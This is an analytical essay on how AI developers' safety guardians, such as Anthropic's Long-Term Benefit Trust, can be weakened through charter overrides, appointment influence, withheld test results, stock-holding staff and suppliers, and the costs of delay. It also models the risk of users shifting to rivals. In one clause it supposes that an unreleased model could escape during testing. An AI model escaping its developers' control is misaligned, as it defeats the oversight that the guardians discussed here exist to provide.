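A mission guardian can have every legal power it needs and still fail to delay a release. Its opponents can weaken it by rewriting its powers, influencing who joins it or withholding test results. Even if its powers stay intact, they can make a delay so damaging that the guardian gives way. Contract terms can protect against most of these pressures, but each useful term has a drawback.

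### Rules, seats and test results

The most direct way to defeat a safety mandate is through an override clause. Anthropic's founders and employees together can probably change the Trust's powers, and under an earlier charter a large enough majority of shareholders could. Fried and Reiter call the shareholder version a "kill switch". If the founder of Larkfield, the fictional developer with a failed safety test, wanted to protect her guardian, she could require its consent to any change in its rights and publish every agreement that affects them. The consent rule would make a bad guardian very hard to remove. Publication has a smaller drawback. It would show opponents exactly which votes they need, but insiders usually know that already, so secrecy mostly disadvantages everyone else.

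Influence over appointments works more slowly and attracts less attention. Anthropic's trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they choose a new trustee, and can renew one another's one-year terms indefinitely, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article based on the final prospectus. The notice gives directors a chance to object to a candidate before the vote. The trustees could become steadily more agreeable even if everyone acts in good faith. A single six-year term would free trustees from needing their colleagues' approval every year, and an outside body such as a university could fill any seat that stayed empty for 60 days. But the company might be stuck with a poor trustee for six years, and the university might choose someone who can't interpret a safety test.

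A company can defeat even a well-chosen guardian by withholding information. Larkfield's guardian needs a right to the testers' reports, its own staff to interpret them, and perhaps computing power to repeat a disputed test. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety. If executives control that 6%, they can delay a guardian's request for computing power until after the launch.

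A charter could reserve a fixed budget and amount of computing power for the guardian. In most weeks the guardian would leave its computers idle or repeat tests the company had already run. More people would also have access to dangerous results, and testers might write less down if they knew the guardian would read every draft.

The guardian of a safety mandate may also give in without being forced to. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that the shareholders who can enforce Anthropic's Trust might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably wouldn't sue trustees who let it take profitable risks. An outside enforcer with no shares, such as a safety charity, would have more reason to sue over those risks. It would need guaranteed funding for lawyers, and an overzealous enforcer could repeatedly sue the trustees over judgment calls.

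### Staff and suppliers who own stock

The economists Hart and Zingales blamed amoral drift mainly on shareholders. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that AI developers guarded against shareholders but left themselves exposed to their own staff and suppliers. Start-ups have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so they pay researchers, and sometimes suppliers, partly in stock. An engineer paid only a salary, or a supplier waiting for payment, wants the company to be stable. Stock gives both a reason to prefer bigger risks, because they share in the gains.

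The chapter calls these people and companies "superstakeholders". They have more leverage than ordinary shareholders because a developer can't train a model without researchers and computers. Sam Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. OpenAI's employees went ahead with their share sale in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. A board that doesn't answer to shareholders may also be slow to notice how staff and suppliers feel. The chapter concludes that drift may be inevitable.

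The evidence for that conclusion is limited. It comes mainly from one episode, Altman's dismissal in November 2023, and the chapter describes its own explanation of the episode as speculative. Staff can also use their leverage in favour of caution, since researchers who joined a company because they were worried about AI could threaten to leave over a reckless launch. There is no public sign of a staff revolt against the 2026 pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, although those pauses may have been too short to provoke one. Anthropic's withdrawal of its general pledge to pause looks like drift, but the company blamed careless competitors, not its staff or suppliers.

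The argument about suppliers has become stronger since 2025. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4% after the listing. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought shares privately at the same time, and five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity. The suppliers' Class N shares generally gain a vote if sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but the founders would still outvote that buyer.

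Suppliers get more leverage from their contracts. Anthropic has promised to spend minimum amounts with Google and Amazon, and must pay them any shortfall. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are simultaneously its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

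Anthropic's deal with the chip designer Broadcom shows how a contract can penalise a delay. Anthropic can issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, to help pay for leased equipment. The interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which cites Fortune. On the full $42 billion, that would add $1.7 billion a year. The notes could then also convert into shares at 85% of the market price, so $1 billion of notes would buy about $1.18 billion of stock. It is unclear what level of revenue triggers these terms, or whether they allow for a safety delay.

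Zinner cautions that such rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But the rights may still influence directors who know about them, even if no supplier makes a threat.

A better contract would ignore revenue lost during a delay the guardian ordered, and let the developer postpone some payments. Suppliers would charge for taking on that risk, and one extra percentage point on $42 billion is $420 million a year. Executives might also describe an ordinary late product as a safety delay, so the contract would need an outside assessor.

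Committed funding also helps, and the simplest kind is cash. Google paid about $10 billion for stock at the listing, which reduced the conditional financing it had promised Anthropic from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic can keep that cash whatever happens to its next model, but it has less financing to draw on later. It also plans to lease more computing capacity directly, partly to depend less on suppliers that compete with it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. That reduces one supplier's hold over the company but commits it to $125.2 billion of lease payments, which would normally continue even if a model was late.

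### Illustration: what a two-month delay costs

Press totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from $518 billion to about $900 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the earlier estimates came from different documents and counted different things. Anthropic's prospectus, amended on 10 November, gives $900.9 billion. Of that, $451.6 billion falls before the end of 2030 and $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

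Not all of this money is firmly committed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of a slightly lower total, from an earlier amendment, was conditional or came with termination rights. The commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, at least $276.2 billion together, are firmer. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) notes that Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the three companies deliver it. The total also leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of arrangements with no fixed price, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

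Suppose Anthropic's directors delay a model by two months, and the company loses 10% of its revenue during that time:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion |
| Two months of revenue at that rate | $11.2 billion |
| Revenue lost to the delay (10%) | $1.1 billion |
| Commitments due in two months, on average | $11.8 billion |

Anthropic could easily afford this loss once. It is 1.6% of the year's commitments and less than 1% of the $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments that the company held in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. The listing then added about $117 billion.

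Shareholders would still easily notice the loss, because revenue would fall while the computing bills stayed the same. Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, which is an operating profit of about $1.8 billion. If the delay saved no costs, it would reduce a quarterly profit of that size by about 60%.

The 10% assumption may also be too low. Michael Burry, an investor sceptical of AI companies, thinks Anthropic's revenue must grow by at least 11.6% a month through 2027 to meet its commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment*. If growth at that rate stopped for two months, revenue would fall about 20% below its earlier path and stay there unless growth later sped up. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that new models drive revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of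 releases to stay competitive. Because releases overlap, a delay to one model may hold up the next.

Repeated delays are a bigger problem. Losing 10% of revenue for a full year would cost Anthropic $6.7 billion at the third-quarter rate. Its commitments due by the end of 2030 exceed its September reserves and listing proceeds combined by about $200 billion. That money has to come from sales, lenders or new investors. A guardian that kept delaying releases would reduce sales and might also deter investors.

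### Paying staff for caution

Anthropic's listing was also set to enrich many of its employees, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests giving staff performance shares, with the number of shares depending on whether the company meets its safety goals over about three years.

The penalty for an accident would have to be large to offset what staff could gain from a launch. Suppose an engineer has 10,000 shares worth $83 each, the price at which Anthropic sold its stock. If a launch would raise the price by 10%, she would gain $83,000. If she would lose half her shares after a serious accident, and the launch has a 1% chance of causing one, her expected loss is only about $4,000. The company could link her shares to test results instead, since models fail tests far more often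 than they cause disasters, but then she would have a reason to make the tests easier. The chapter recommends an outside referee such as the Trust, because a board that had already drifted from the safety mandate could change the measure. It adds that some dangers may take much longer than three years to appear.

Another remedy is to pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares. The chapter describes raising money through cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the company's mission, which would cost existing shareholders money. According to the chapter, a private start-up probably could not find enough buyers for this debt. A listed company can reach many more buyers, but $5 billion of such debt would cover only 7% of Anthropic's commitments for the year. Cash also gives employees less reason to stay.

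Mint reports that each founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock he held at the listing without losing a say over the Class F share. A founder who did this would have little to gain from a profitable launch, which removes one motive for recklessness, but also little to lose if the launch ruined the company.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also be too strong, not only too weak as the drift argument assumes. They call guardians "agents without principals" because they act on behalf of society, but nobody in society can instruct or dismiss them. A company also can't reward guardians for benefiting humanity the way it can reward a manager for raising profits, because the goal is too open-ended. Guardians can therefore follow their own interpretation of the mission at investors' expense, and may damage the mission as well.

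Fried and Reiter draw their evidence from Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the two companies whose guardians investors could not remove. They think Altman's dismissal from OpenAI backfired, as the dispute over Israel had at Ben & Jerry's, partly because some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers later started companies that could compete with it. They expect few companies to choose such guardians again. They think a kill switch for investors would limit the danger, but accept that it would make guardians less able to protect the public.

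The argument rests on only two cases, and neither fits it perfectly. Unilever, not the directors, made the sales in Israel permanent. OpenAI's directors put their investors' money at risk, but the share sale in February 2024 suggests that the investors ended up richer. Fried and Reiter leave out Patagonia because it has no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk because their owners' missions mostly agree with investors' interests. These exclusions are a reasonable way to isolate the conflict, but they leave only three companies, including Anthropic.

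An independent guardian can still judge badly, but giving investors a kill switch restores the pressure that the guardian was supposed to resist. Narrowing the guardian's power would limit the damage from bad judgment without restoring that pressure. If Larkfield's guardian could block only models that had failed a written test, it couldn't start a boycott or dismiss a chief executive it distrusted, but it also couldn't block a dangerous model that passed. Appointing an enforcer with no shares, and requiring the guardian to publish its reasons for each refusal, would make the guardian answerable without handing the decision back to investors.

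### Illustration: when users move to a rival

Fried and Reiter also doubt that one or two careful companies can do much good, because "unguarded" competitors will rush to take the business they give up. No contract between Larkfield and its guardian can prevent this.

Let *a* be the risk from Larkfield's model if the company releases it. If Larkfield withholds the model, a share *s* of its use moves to a rival's model, and the rest doesn't happen. Let *b* be the risk the rival's model would pose if it took over all of that use. Withholding then lowers total risk only if *a* is greater than *s* times *b*. Suppose the rival is more careless, so that *a* is 1 and *b* is 1.5:

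| Share of use that moves (*s*) | Risk if Larkfield releases | Risk if Larkfield withholds | Effect of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | Risk rises by 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | Risk falls by 25% |

Releasing a dangerous model and withholding it are equally risky if two-thirds of its use would move to competitors. If more than that would move, a guardian could make the world more dangerous by refusing to release the model. This is the strongest argument executives can make to the guardian.

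But the formula treats all users alike, although somebody planning to attack a water utility will search harder for a substitute than somebody who wants help with emails. Half of the ordinary users might give up while nearly all the attackers switch to a rival's model. The formula also leaves out what the companies do during a delay. Larkfield could use four months to repair its model, and the rival could use the extra revenue to build a more powerful one. Larkfield's delay might prompt the rival to hurry into the opening, or it might make it easier for the rival's directors to delay too. The formula also omits the benefits of a release, such as helping the utility's engineers find the flaw before an attacker does, and the danger that an unreleased model escapes during testing.

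The result also depends heavily on who estimates the numbers. Nobody can measure *s* or *b* accurately beforehand, and executives who want to go ahead can justify a launch by assuming that the rival is reckless and that every user will switch. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the Trust's approval when a similar comparison plays a major role in a decision. The trustees would be better placed to refuse with their own estimate, but commissioning one takes time, and users may already be leaving by then.

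### The same sums under a law or an agreement

A law that applied to every developer could reverse the result. Suppose the law made the rival pass the same test as Larkfield, and this cut *b* from 1.5 to 0.5. Withholding the model would then reduce the risk from 1 to 0.4, even if 80% of the use moved to the rival. The main developers could also agree to delay together. If only 20% of the use then moved, all of it to careless companies outside the agreement, the risk would fall to 0.3.

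The delay would also cost less, because customers would have fewer alternatives. If Anthropic lost 2% of its revenue over two months instead of 10%, the cost would fall from $1.1 billion to about $220 million. Its computing bills would stay the same unless its suppliers also agreed to wait.

Anthropic's apparent reluctance to slow down alone makes sense if it expects most of its users to move to competitors, but the reluctance also suits its finances, since it has $70.7 billion to pay in a year. An agreement between competitors to hold back products could break antitrust law unless the government approved it. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that people who take the dangers of AI seriously should not leave them to private arrangements at all.

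Either approach would need inspectors and penalties, because a developer that secretly continued would gain the customers the others had given up. If cheating earned a company $1.1 billion and inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed $2.2 billion for cheating to lose money on average.
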